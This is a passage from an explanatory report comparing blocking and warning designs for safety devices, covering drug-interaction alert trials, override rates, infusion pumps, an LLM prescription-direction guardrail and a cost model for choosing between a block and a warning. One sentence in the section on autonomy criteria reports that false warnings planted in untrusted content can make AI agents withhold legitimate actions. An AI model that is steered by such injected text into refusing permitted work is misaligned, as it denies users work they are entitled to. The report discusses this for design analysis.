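$$P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{q\,o_F}{q\,o_F + (1-q)\,o_T}.$$

This is greater than $q$ only if $o_F$ is greater than $o_T$. It is 82% at the first hospital and 60% at the second, where the overrides are no better than a random sample of the blocks. Investigators have to review the orders that doctors abandoned, as well as those they placed by overriding a block, to tell which kind of hospital they are studying.

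### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

The best-known trial of an overridable block concerned warfarin, a common drug that prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom, the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist who led the trial, described this as one of very few drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

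Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a new alert or to the usual practice. Nearly all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, if a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, the new alert opened a window stating that the order could not go through. The clinician could lift the block only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Anyone with a different reason had to bypass the software and phone the pharmacist.

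The team called this a "nearly hard stop" and deliberately made it inconvenient. Clinicians could lift the block alone only if the patient needed protection from *Pneumocystis*. For all other patients they needed the pharmacist, which made the alert a hard stop in the strict sense. Patients in the comparison group had some protection too, since pharmacists already phoned prescribers who ordered the two drugs together. But under that usual practice an order went ahead unless a pharmacist intervened, whereas the new alert blocked it unless the clinician acted.

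| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth of those in the comparison group. But the trial ended after six of its planned seven months because four patients in the new group had to wait for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Some delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

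The university's ethics board had objected to the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. It let the trial proceed on condition that someone monitored the patients for harm, and this monitoring revealed the delays.

Supporters of blocking cite the 57%, four times the figure for the usual practice, while supporters of advice cite the four delays. The latter can argue that if even one of the most clear-cut interactions in medicine has legitimate exceptions, hard stops for ordinary interactions would do worse.

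If the clinicians with the new alert had behaved like the others, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, with one treatment delayed for every 21 of these. That is an excellent result if several of those 85 patients would have bled badly and a poor one if none would have, but the trial's main measure did not capture bleeding.

A clinician who gave up on a necessary drug also counts as a success, just like one who noticed a mistake. So does a clinician who reordered the drug after eleven minutes. Some pharmacists in the comparison group may have phoned after the ten minutes were over, in which case the 13.5% understates the effect of the usual practice.

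People who favour overridable blocks can reply that the trial tested a badly designed override. The software accepted preventing an infection as a reason to override the block, but *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that the delayed antibiotic was needed to treat one. A longer list of accepted reasons might have prevented the delay for the two patients who needed the antibiotic. It would have helped less with the other two, whose clinicians had inadvertently stopped their warfarin. Those clinicians might have needed a reminder that the order was still incomplete.

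This reply is plausible, but the trial doesn't confirm it. Clinicians re-entered 83 orders despite the block, and the published totals don't show how many were justified. The trial is strong evidence that clinicians override fewer blocks when doing so takes more effort, but it doesn't show whether they override the right ones. The hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call instead, and about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reasons such as HIV.

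### A warning that asked for a reason

The same group ran a second trial over much the same period, with an alert that was much easier to override. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, which also increase the risk of bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. The comparison group saw a commercial message box that warned against the combination and required no response. The other group had to respond before continuing, by giving a "reason for override" according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*.

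Requiring a reason made no detectable difference. Clinicians dropped the order after 114 of 464 alerts that required a reason (25%) and after 154 of 560 that did not (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. That range includes both a modest benefit and a substantial increase in inappropriate orders, but it excludes an effect close to that of the nearly hard stop.

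The two trials involved different drugs, so the difference in their results may not be due only to requiring a phone call rather than a typed reason. Clinicians may have thought NSAIDs were less dangerous with warfarin than the antibiotic was. Still, both alerts gave clinicians a moment to reconsider, and only the one that was hard to override had much effect.

One explanation is that giving a reason takes almost no effort when nobody checks it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended", a promise that the software accepts immediately. Providers wrote an explanation in their own words in under 4% of cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome,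 a dangerous drug reaction. A typed reason might work better if a pharmacist read it and followed up, but that would be closer to a second person's approval.

### Hard stops in other hospitals

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. They used the strict definition, but the devices in the review included forms that users could get past by filling in a required field, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

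Eleven of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops worked better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, both types worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. None of the four compared how often the two designs harmed patients, including by delaying treatment, the problem that ended the Philadelphia trial.

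Hard stops showed their clearest benefit with duplicate laboratory tests. In *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a hard stop on duplicates saved $16.08 per alert, compared with $3.52 for a softer alert. Duplicate tests are an easy case for blocking, because the doctor usually has a recent result already. At another hospital, doctors had to phone the laboratory director to order an expensive panel of tests for gut infections, and the hospital saved about $53,600 a year.

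Staff disliked some of the hard stops and found ways round them. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, but they recorded it no more often than before, and some stopped using the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. Doctors facing a compulsory pain assessment often took the quickest route through the form, even when this produced contradictory records. Getting round a stop with false information is worse than openly refusing to comply, because the next doctor may believe the record.

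Other hospitals had few complaints. Their staff had helped design the stops, the designers had responded quickly to feedback, or the stops had rarely appeared.

The wider evidence on prescribing alerts is favourable but weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies published up to 2025, of which 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. These included all four studies that tested only passive alerts, so alerts can help without interrupting anyone. But randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than non-randomised studies did (50 of 56). Only two of the randomised trials clearly concealed in advance which group each participant would join, and only 12 of the non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. The real benefit is probably smaller than the 84% figure suggests.

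Eleven of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven found improvements such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One of the newest, a randomised trial in intensive care by Bakker and colleagues, found that drug interaction alerts reduced high-risk combinations and shortened stays. In another study, infections after surgery increased, though the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

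### What override rates show

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies, close to the 49% to 96% mentioned earlier. Expert reviewers (pharmacists, doctors or nurses) had checked patients' charts and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. These judgements were consistent between reviewers and related to harm. In one study, there were 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

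Many people attribute high override rates to *alert fatigue*, in which doctors who see too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, learn to dismiss them all. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a measure of it in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review defined a measure, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

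Poly and colleagues report that doctors in Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing overrode different types of alert at very different rates. Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because doctors who were simply tired of alerts should override every type at about the same rate. The table shows six of the eight types.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
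|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Preferred drug list | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |

Doctors with good judgement would override most often where the alerts are mostly irrelevant. These doctors did so for allergy alerts, many of which rest on old or inaccurate records. But they also overrode 78% of the kidney alerts, and reviewers disagreed with 88% of those decisions, so doctors dismissed a warning that reviewers considered sound in 69% of all kidney alerts. Reviewers agreed with only 12% of the overrides, which means the doctors were singling out irrelevant alerts only if fewer than 12% of all kidney alerts were irrelevant.

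Results elsewhere can be very different. In another study, doctors overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 88% of the overrides. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides that reviewers approved ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. So a hospital can't use the category of alert alone to decide where to put hard stops. It has to look at its own alerts and patients, and probably at individual pairs of drugs.

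Data from a large emergency department are weak evidence that doctors are more careful when more is at stake. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts, of which doctors overrode 64%. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Senior doctors overrode 56% and residents 64%. These differences remained after adjustment for other factors, but they are small.

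Researchers can also miscount how often physicians accept alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both overridden and accepted alerts, which a test of selectivity requires. It found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert entered the same order again, so the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. Strom's group counted only repeats within ten minutes, and a longer window might have made its nearly hard stop look less effective.

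### Fewer alerts, and AI that filters them

If irrelevant alerts make doctors ignore important ones, hospitals should rank alerts by the harm they might prevent and interrupt doctors only for the worst. Poly and colleagues recommend this, and suggest starting with allergy, duplicate and preferred-drug alerts, since reviewers agreed with so many overrides of those alerts. Hospitals would then use the nearly hard stop only for a few dangerous combinations, and show milder risks as notes that nobody has to dismiss.

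Ray and colleagues warn that narrowing the alerts could be the wrong remedy for drug interactions. The doctors in Nanji's study may have underestimated the danger rather than grown tired of the alerts. If so, the hospital should display the severity of each interaction more clearly, and narrowing the alerts could remove some that a patient needed.

Software could also filter alerts for each patient. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cite a study of several US hospitals in which kidney alerts tailored to the patient's situation led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts did. They expect machine learning to extend this approach, but most studies of AI alerts have each covered only one site. They also worry that such systems will perform worse for some groups of patients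 and make staff less vigilant.

The easiest training data to get for the filter are records of which alerts doctors overrode, because every hospital has them. At a hospital like the one in the table, a filter trained on those records would learn to hide kidney alerts, since doctors dismissed 78% of them, even though most of those alerts were justified. Training on expert reviewers' judgements would avoid this, but the reviewers would have to read thousands of charts. Doctors also can't override an alert they never see, so the override rate won't include alerts the filter wrongly hides.

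### Infusion pumps and pain pumps

A "smart" infusion pump has both a soft stop and a hard stop. It delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate and stores a *drug library*, a list of dose limits that the hospital has chosen for each drug and type of ward. The nurse selects the ward and the drug, then enters the concentration, the dose and, for some drugs, the patient's weight. If the dose is within the soft limits, the infusion can start. If the dose is beyond a soft limit, the pump sounds an alert and the nurse must confirm or change the dose. If it is beyond a hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse enters a different dose.

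Suppose a drug has an upper soft limit of 20 units an hour and a hard limit of 40. If a nurse means to enter 12 but types 120, the pump blocks the dose. A nurse who deliberately enters 22, because the patient has responded poorly to less, only has to confirm it. This works because doses further from the normal range are more likely to be mistakes. A slipped decimal point multiplies a dose by ten, while an unusual dose that a doctor intended is more often close to the normal range.

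The pump can't detect an error that stays within the limits, such as typing 15 instead of 12. If the nurse selects the wrong drug, the pump checks the dose against the wrong limits. Many pumps also let staff run an infusion without the drug library, which skips both limits. That mode is useful for a new drug, but it also gives a hurried nurse an easy way to bypass the block.

Patients can't override the block on the patient-controlled pain pumps mentioned earlier, but it lifts with time. When a patient presses the button, the pump delivers a dose only if the lockout interval has passed and the dose would not push the total over its limit. Otherwise the pump gives no drug, though many pumps record the press so that staff can see when a patient needs more relief.

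Suppose the dose is 1 mg, the lockout is 8 minutes and the limit is 20 mg in four hours. The lockout alone would allow about 30 doses in that time. With the limit, a patient who presses constantly receives the twentieth dose after 152 minutes and then has to wait. The lockout gives each dose time to work before the patient can receive another, and the limit prevents individually safe doses from adding up to an overdose.

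Patients who become too drowsy stop pressing the button, which provides another safeguard. It fails if a well-meaning relative presses the button for a sleeping patient, or if a nurse programs the wrong concentration, because the pump then counts every dose incorrectly. A patient who needs more relief than the limits allow has to ask a clinician to change them, so exceeding the limits requires a second person's approval. Shneiderman proposes that a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps for such problems, and that the pumps explain to patients why they limit the drug.

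### A language model that withholds its suggestion

A block can also apply to a machine's advice and leave the person free to act. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Amazon Pharmacy, described in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. Technicians there turn a prescriber's shorthand into clear directions for the patient, and a pharmacist checks the result. A mistake can be lethal, for example if a patient takes a weekly dose of methotrexate every day.

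The system, MEDIC, first standardises the prescriber's text with fixed rules. A small language model, trained on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled and on synthetic variations of them, then picks out components such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, MEDIC assembles these into a sentence and applies five fixed rules, or guardrails. It withholds the suggestion if

- a component conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database;
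- a core component has more than one value;
- there is a dose but no verb;
- the frequency is missing;
- the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The technician then writes the directions without help. A false block therefore means some extra typing, which is far less harmful than making a patient wait days for an antibiotic, as happened in Philadelphia.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a language model that was trained on 1.5 million past directions, had no guardrails and always gave an answer. Reviewers examined both systems' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted potential near misses, meaning errors that a pharmacist would have to catch if the technician didn't. The comparison model produced 1.51 times as many of these as MEDIC overall, but 0.58 times as many in the roughly 80% of cases where MEDIC gave an answer. Its total was higher because of the errors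 it made in the cases where MEDIC gave no answer.

These ratios also show how well the guardrails targeted risky cases. For every near miss with MEDIC, the other model had 0.58 in the 80% of cases that passed the guardrails and 0.93 in the 20% that did not. Its error rate was therefore about six times as high in the blocked cases. For confidentiality, the company rounded the 80% to the nearest multiple of 20, so the true ratio could be from about four to fourteen. The fixed rules identified risky prescriptions far better than the model's own confidence score, which was misleadingly high for those prescriptions. The obvious next design would put the guardrails on the better model.

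The comparison favors MEDIC because it counts a withheld suggestion as no error, although a technician working alone can also make mistakes. The live test in the pharmacy is more informative because it covered technicians' work as well. Near misses in directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison with an older system, so other changes may have contributed. MEDIC also offered suggestions more often than the older system, and technicians accepted more of them and edited them less.

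MEDIC also has a warning function, which compares the technician's typed directions with the prescriber's and flags any clinical difference. In a test, it flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had caught. It was less accurate in daily use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

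## When a block costs less than a warning: error rates, stakes and reversibility

A false block that adds a minute of typing, as MEDIC's do, is worth accepting to prevent a fairly small harm. If a false block delays treatment for days, as in Philadelphia, the device has to prevent something much worse. How much worse depends on how often the device is wrong and what people would have done if it had only warned them.

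*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a simple test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the expected losses from each one's misses and false alarms, given how often failures occur. The same method can compare a blocking device with a warning device that uses the same sensor.

### The cost of blocking and the cost of warning

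| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Base rate, the share of attempted acts that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 |
| $s$ | Share of harmful acts that the device detects | 95% |
| $f$ | Share of legitimate acts that the device flags by mistake | 1% |
| $h$ | Heeding rate for true warnings | 50% |
| $g$ | Heeding rate for false warnings | 10% |
| $H$ | Cost of one harm | |
| $B$ | Cost of stopping one legitimate act | |

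Harmful acts that the sensor misses go ahead under either design, so they don't affect the comparison. The designs differ only when the device flags an act and the person would ignore a warning. For each attempted act, the chance that it is harmful, that the device flags it and that the person ignores the warning is $q\,s\,(1-h)$. A block would prevent that harm, saving $H$. The chance that the act is legitimate, that the device flags it anyway and that the person would rightly ignore the warning is $(1-q)\,f\,(1-g)$. A block would stop that act, at a cost of $B$. The block is therefore cheaper when

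$$q\,s\,(1-h)\,H > (1-q)\,f\,(1-g)\,B.$$

With the example values, 1,000 of every million attempted acts are harmful, and the device flags 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 legitimate acts, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. A block stops every flagged act, while a warning stops 475 of the harmful acts and 999 of the legitimate ones. Replacing the warning with a block prevents 475 more harms but stops 8,991 more legitimate acts, or about 19 for each additional harm prevented. The block is better if a harm is more than about 19 times as bad as a false block.

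A device that blocks people can be worth using even when 91% of its flags are wrong. If each false block requires a two-minute phone call and each harm is a serious bleed, 19 calls are a small burden compared with the harm prevented.

Designers can also choose to install nothing. With the same values, no device is best when a harm is less than about 2.1 times as bad as stopping a legitimate act, a warning is best when it is between 2.1 and 19 times as bad, and a block is best above 19. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for AI assistants that choose between staying silent, asking and acting. If each option's value changes in a straight line with the probability that the user needs help, the best choice can change only where two of the lines cross.

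The middle range exists only because people heed true warnings more often than false ones. If they heeded both equally often ($h = g$), the cost of warning would always lie between the cost of blocking and the cost of doing nothing, so one of those two would be at least as good as warning.

### Rare harms

Dividing both sides of the formula shows what determines the ratio:

$$\frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{f}{s}\cdot\frac{1-g}{1-h}.$$

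The first factor, 999 in the example, is the number of legitimate acts for each harmful one. The second, 0.0105, reflects the sensor's errors, and the third, 1.8, reflects how people respond to warnings. Their product is about 19. A better sensor might reduce the second factor tenfold, but the first can be thousands of times larger in one setting than in another.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are true | Warning beats no device when $H/B$ exceeds | Block beats warning when $H/B$ exceeds |
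|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2.1 | 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 21 | 190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 210 | 1,900 |

If a harm is 100 times as bad as a false block, the same device should block when one act in 1,000 is harmful, warn when one in 10,000 is, and stay off when one in 100,000 is. This reasoning also supports requiring speed limiters only for repeat offenders, who are more likely to cause harm.

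The comparison so far uses the same threshold for both devices, which understates how well a block can perform. A designer could raise the block's threshold so that the sensor flags only 0.1% of legitimate acts. In the standard model of detection, a sensor with the same sensitivity $d'$ (about 4) would then catch 81% of harmful acts instead of 95%. In a million attempts, this block would stop about 810 harmful acts and 999 legitimate ones. The warning at the original threshold stops only 475 harmful acts and the same number of legitimate ones, so the stricter block is better however harmful each kind of error is.

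A stricter warning might also work better, because about 45% of its flags would be true and people might heed it much more often. A fair comparison therefore uses the best threshold for each design. A company that turns an existing warning into a block without changing the threshold will probably stop far too many legitimate acts.

### When someone can undo the harm

Suppose a harm costs 10,000 and a false block costs 100. With the original example values, the ratio is 100 and the block easily wins. Now suppose someone can undo the harm nine times in ten, at a cost of 100 each time. The expected cost of a harm falls to

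$$0.1 \times 10{,}000 + 0.9 \times 100 = 1{,}090.$$

The ratio is now 10.9, and the warning costs less than the block. Over a million attempts, the total cost is about 672,000 with the warning and about 1,054,000 with the block. It would be 1,090,000 with no device, so the block is barely worth installing.

The warning has a lower expected loss than the block once people can undo about 82% of the harms. If they can undo 90%, the expected loss from the warning is 1,090, of which 1,000 comes from harms they can't undo and 90 from repairs. Raising the share they can undo to 99% would cut the total to 199, whereas eliminating the loss from repairs would cut it only to 1,000.

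The existence of a remedy doesn't show how often it will work. An antidote can reverse many opioid overdoses, but only if someone notices that the patient has stopped breathing. Designers who rely on reversibility should measure how often people have repaired the harm in time, out of all cases, including those nobody noticed.

### When someone can undo the block

The loss from a false block also depends on whether someone can undo it. Suppose the loss is 100 when the person misses the chance to act, but nine times in ten the person can go ahead after a short delay, and the loss is only 5. The average loss from a false block then falls from 100 to 14.5. The reduced harm of 1,090 is about 75 times that, so blocking is again the better choice. A quick release can therefore change which device is better without any improvement in the sensor.

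Someone has to decide whether to release the block, though, and that takes time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar choice for a robot that has failed at a task. The robot can attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis, or ask a person one question first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected cost is $11 - 10p$ for acting at once and $6 - 1.5p$ for asking, which includes 3 for the question itself. The robot should ask if $p$ is 0.4, because the expected cost is then 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting at once, but it should act at once if $p$ is 0.8.

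The two options carry the same expected penalty when the robot's diagnosis is right 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking a question were only 1, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis was right more than 82% of the time. If the penalty were 10, it should never ask. A hospital faces much the same choice when it decides which orders need a pharmacist's approval. It can reasonably require approval for many more orders if a pharmacist answers at once than if doctors have to wait on the phone.

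A block is more disruptive when the person who can lift it is often away, because users have to wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an AI agent that can keep searching for a missing fact or ask a busy human. In its numerical example, the agent should ask at once if the cost of submitting the question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. People who need a block lifted probably behave similarly. For example, a doctor would look longer for another way to place an order if the pharmacist were harder to reach.

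### Waiting for information

Economists have a way to value a delay before an irreversible act. A forest cleared this year can't be brought back next year, so keeping it for now leaves both choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping the forest has an extra value, called *quasi-option value*, when people may learn more about its worth.

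Suppose clearing the forest now is worth 100. Keeping it is worth 150 if its plants turn out to be useful in medicine and 20 if they don't, with equal chances, so 85 on average. If the decision had to be final today, clearing would be better. But suppose a survey will show within a year whether the plants are useful, and clearing the forest a year late is worth 90. Waiting is then worth 150 half the time and 90 the other half, or 120 on average, which is 20 more than clearing now.

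Waiting is worthwhile here only because the survey will produce an answer. Without the survey, waiting could at best turn 100 into 90. As OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it, if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay." The delay must also be reasonably safe. If a year's wait did 25 worth of damage, the value of waiting would fall to 95, and clearing the forest now would again be better. The chapter gives global warming as an example. Postponing controls avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the planet warms in the meantime, which may also be irreversible.

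The 20 is the net gain from waiting. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) uses the term quasi-option value only for the value of learning once people have decided to keep the forest for now. That value is 30 in this example, because someone who waits gets 120 with learning and 90 without it. The distinction matters because learning can be valuable even when waiting is worse overall than acting now.

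A block that holds a drug order while a pharmacist checks the patient's records can have quasi-option value, because the check produces information and most patients can safely wait a few minutes. A block that nobody reviews produces no information, so this argument doesn't support it, although it may still have a lower expected cost than a warning. Waiting wasn't safe for the four Philadelphia patients. A locked gun meets neither condition for a police officer facing a gunman, because the delay may be fatal and the officer learns nothing useful from it.

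*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this kind of option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. If the pharmacist approves nearly every order after looking at the chart, the check reveals little, so holding the orders is worth little. Hanemann also found that some conclusions change when people can choose a middle course, as a doctor can by starting with a lower dose.

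A request for confirmation is another way to delay an act. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation in case a command was a mistake. If the act is irreversible, the delay also leaves the person free to change course for longer. As people become more error-prone, the robot may ask more often at first and then less often, because a person who makes many mistakes may also fail to confirm a correct command.

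Quasi-option value can be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits properly. Designers of blocks should likewise start with good estimates of $H$ and $B$.

### Five criteria and the levels of automation

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses five criteria to decide how much AI systems may do alone when they write, defend and test software. Each criterion corresponds to part of the cost formula.

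| Criterion | Question | Terms it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How severe is the harm if the action is wrong? | $H$ |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action, and how quickly? | $H$, or $B$ if the action is itself a block |
| Time-criticality | Is there enough time for a competent person to review it? | $h$ and $g$ |
| Verifiability | Is there an independent way to check it? | $s$ and $f$ |
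| Adversarial exposure | Can an attacker influence the information it depends on? | $s$ and $f$ |

Under Ghanem's rules, a machine may act without supervision only if people can undo the action quickly, the consequences are small, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence. When there is no time for review, the machine may act within limits a person set in advance, if someone can undo the action or check it reliably. For example, a security system may block a suspicious source of network traffic if the block expires automatically. A person must approve the action first when the consequences are serious or hard to undo and there is time for review. The machine may only advise when no good check exists and either the stakes or the exposure to attackers is high.

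Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost." In the example above, reversibility reduced the expected harm by a factor of nine. But lowering the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 changed the required ratio by a factor of 100, and the base rate isn't among the five criteria.

The cost formula can also favor a block where Ghanem's rules allow only advice. An AI agent that wrongly reconfigures a power station causes harm directly, while a device that wrongly stops someone from reconfiguring it may cause only a delay. High stakes and an unreliable sensor are good reasons to keep a machine from acting, but it may still be acceptable to let the machine block actions if the blocks do little harm and can be lifted quickly. Attackers can exploit this permission to block. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that false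 warnings planted in untrusted content can make AI agents withhold legitimate actions.

Ghanem's framework is based on argument rather than an experiment, and each organisation has to decide what counts as "high" or "low". The rules also overlap. If an action is hard to undo but meets every other condition for full autonomy, one rule allows it within preset limits and another requires prior approval.

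Older work on *levels of automation* focused more on the operator. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the ten-level scale to four functions: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. For example, Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reports that a US committee on air traffic control recommended a high level of automation for collecting and analysing information but wanted controllers to keep making most decisions.

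Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors. Ghanem's criteria reverse this emphasis by describing the action rather than the person. Both sets of criteria matter for the cost formula, because an overloaded or complacent operator will respond to warnings differently.

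A pure block is hard to place on the ten-level scale because it stops the person's action, whereas level 6 lets the person veto the machine's.

When time is short, the best design can change within a few seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it and start to brake. Inagaki calculated the expected losses, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and concluded that the pilot should have the final say when the aircraft is far below V1. Close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

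Inagaki suggested replacing the message "Engine failure", which means stop before V1 and go after it, with a direct instruction to go or abort. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when the computer could take over. This is evidence for automation rather than for a pure block, but in both cases a warning can't help someone who has no time to act on it.

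### Who pays, and in what currency

The formula adds up costs as if one person bore them all. Suppose again that a harm costs 10,000 and a false block costs 100, but the user bears only a tenth of the harm and the whole cost of a false block. The ratio of harm to false block is then 10 for the user, which favors a warning, but 100 for everyone together, which favors a block. A driver and a pedestrian can therefore disagree about a speed limiter even if they agree on how often it errs.

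The average harm from a false block also doesn't show how that harm is distributed. An average of 100 units could mean that everyone wrongly blocked suffers about the same harm, or that 99 people in 100 suffer none and one suffers 10,000 units. If that one person is usually an emergency patient, the device needs an exception for emergencies, regardless of the total harm.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two harms, so it doesn't require putting a price on a death, which many people refuse to do. A hospital can ask its doctors whether they would accept 19 unnecessary phone calls to prevent one serious bleed. That question is easier to answer than how much a bleed is worth in dollars.

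Another approach is to cap some risks instead of weighing them against benefits. Tang and colleagues allow an AI assistant to take an action only if the user has authorised it and the probability of a severe loss stays below a fixed bound, however convenient the action would be. This works well when refusing is safe. When a false block can also kill, as it can with a gun or an urgently needed drug, limiting one kind of death may increase the other, so someone still has to compare the two.

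### Heeding rates that fall

The formula treats $h$ and $g$ as fixed, but false alarms can change both. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to comply with weather warnings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 and positive ones in 14. Some staff ignored the alarms, and others turned them off or avoided them.

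The remedy for alert fatigue depends on why people stop paying attention. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload, where people have too much to sort through, from desensitisation, where they see the same alert repeatedly. Removing repeated alerts would help with both, but an overloaded doctor may also need less work.

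A drop in how often people heed warnings matters most when harms are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one flag in 1,050 is true, and people probably won't keep heeding half of the true warnings. If $h$ falls to 5% and $g$ to 1%, the ratio needed for a block to beat a warning drops from about 1,900 to about 1,100.

The required ratio can't drop much further. Once everyone ignores the warning, the block still has to be better than no device, which requires a ratio of about 1,050. So people ignoring a warning isn't enough to justify replacing it with a block.

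### Unknown base rates

Even if nobody knows exactly how often people attempt a harmful act, a rough estimate can be enough to choose between a block and a warning. If a harm is 100 times as bad as a false block, the block in the example is the better choice whenever more than about 1 act in 5,300 is harmful. A designer who believes the rate is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000 can therefore choose the block, but one who can say only that it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 needs more evidence, because that range extends to both sides of the threshold.

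Counting harmful acts also requires people to agree on which acts are harmful. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students read 156 scenarios and judged whether an AI agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who disagree this much will estimate different base rates from the same records.

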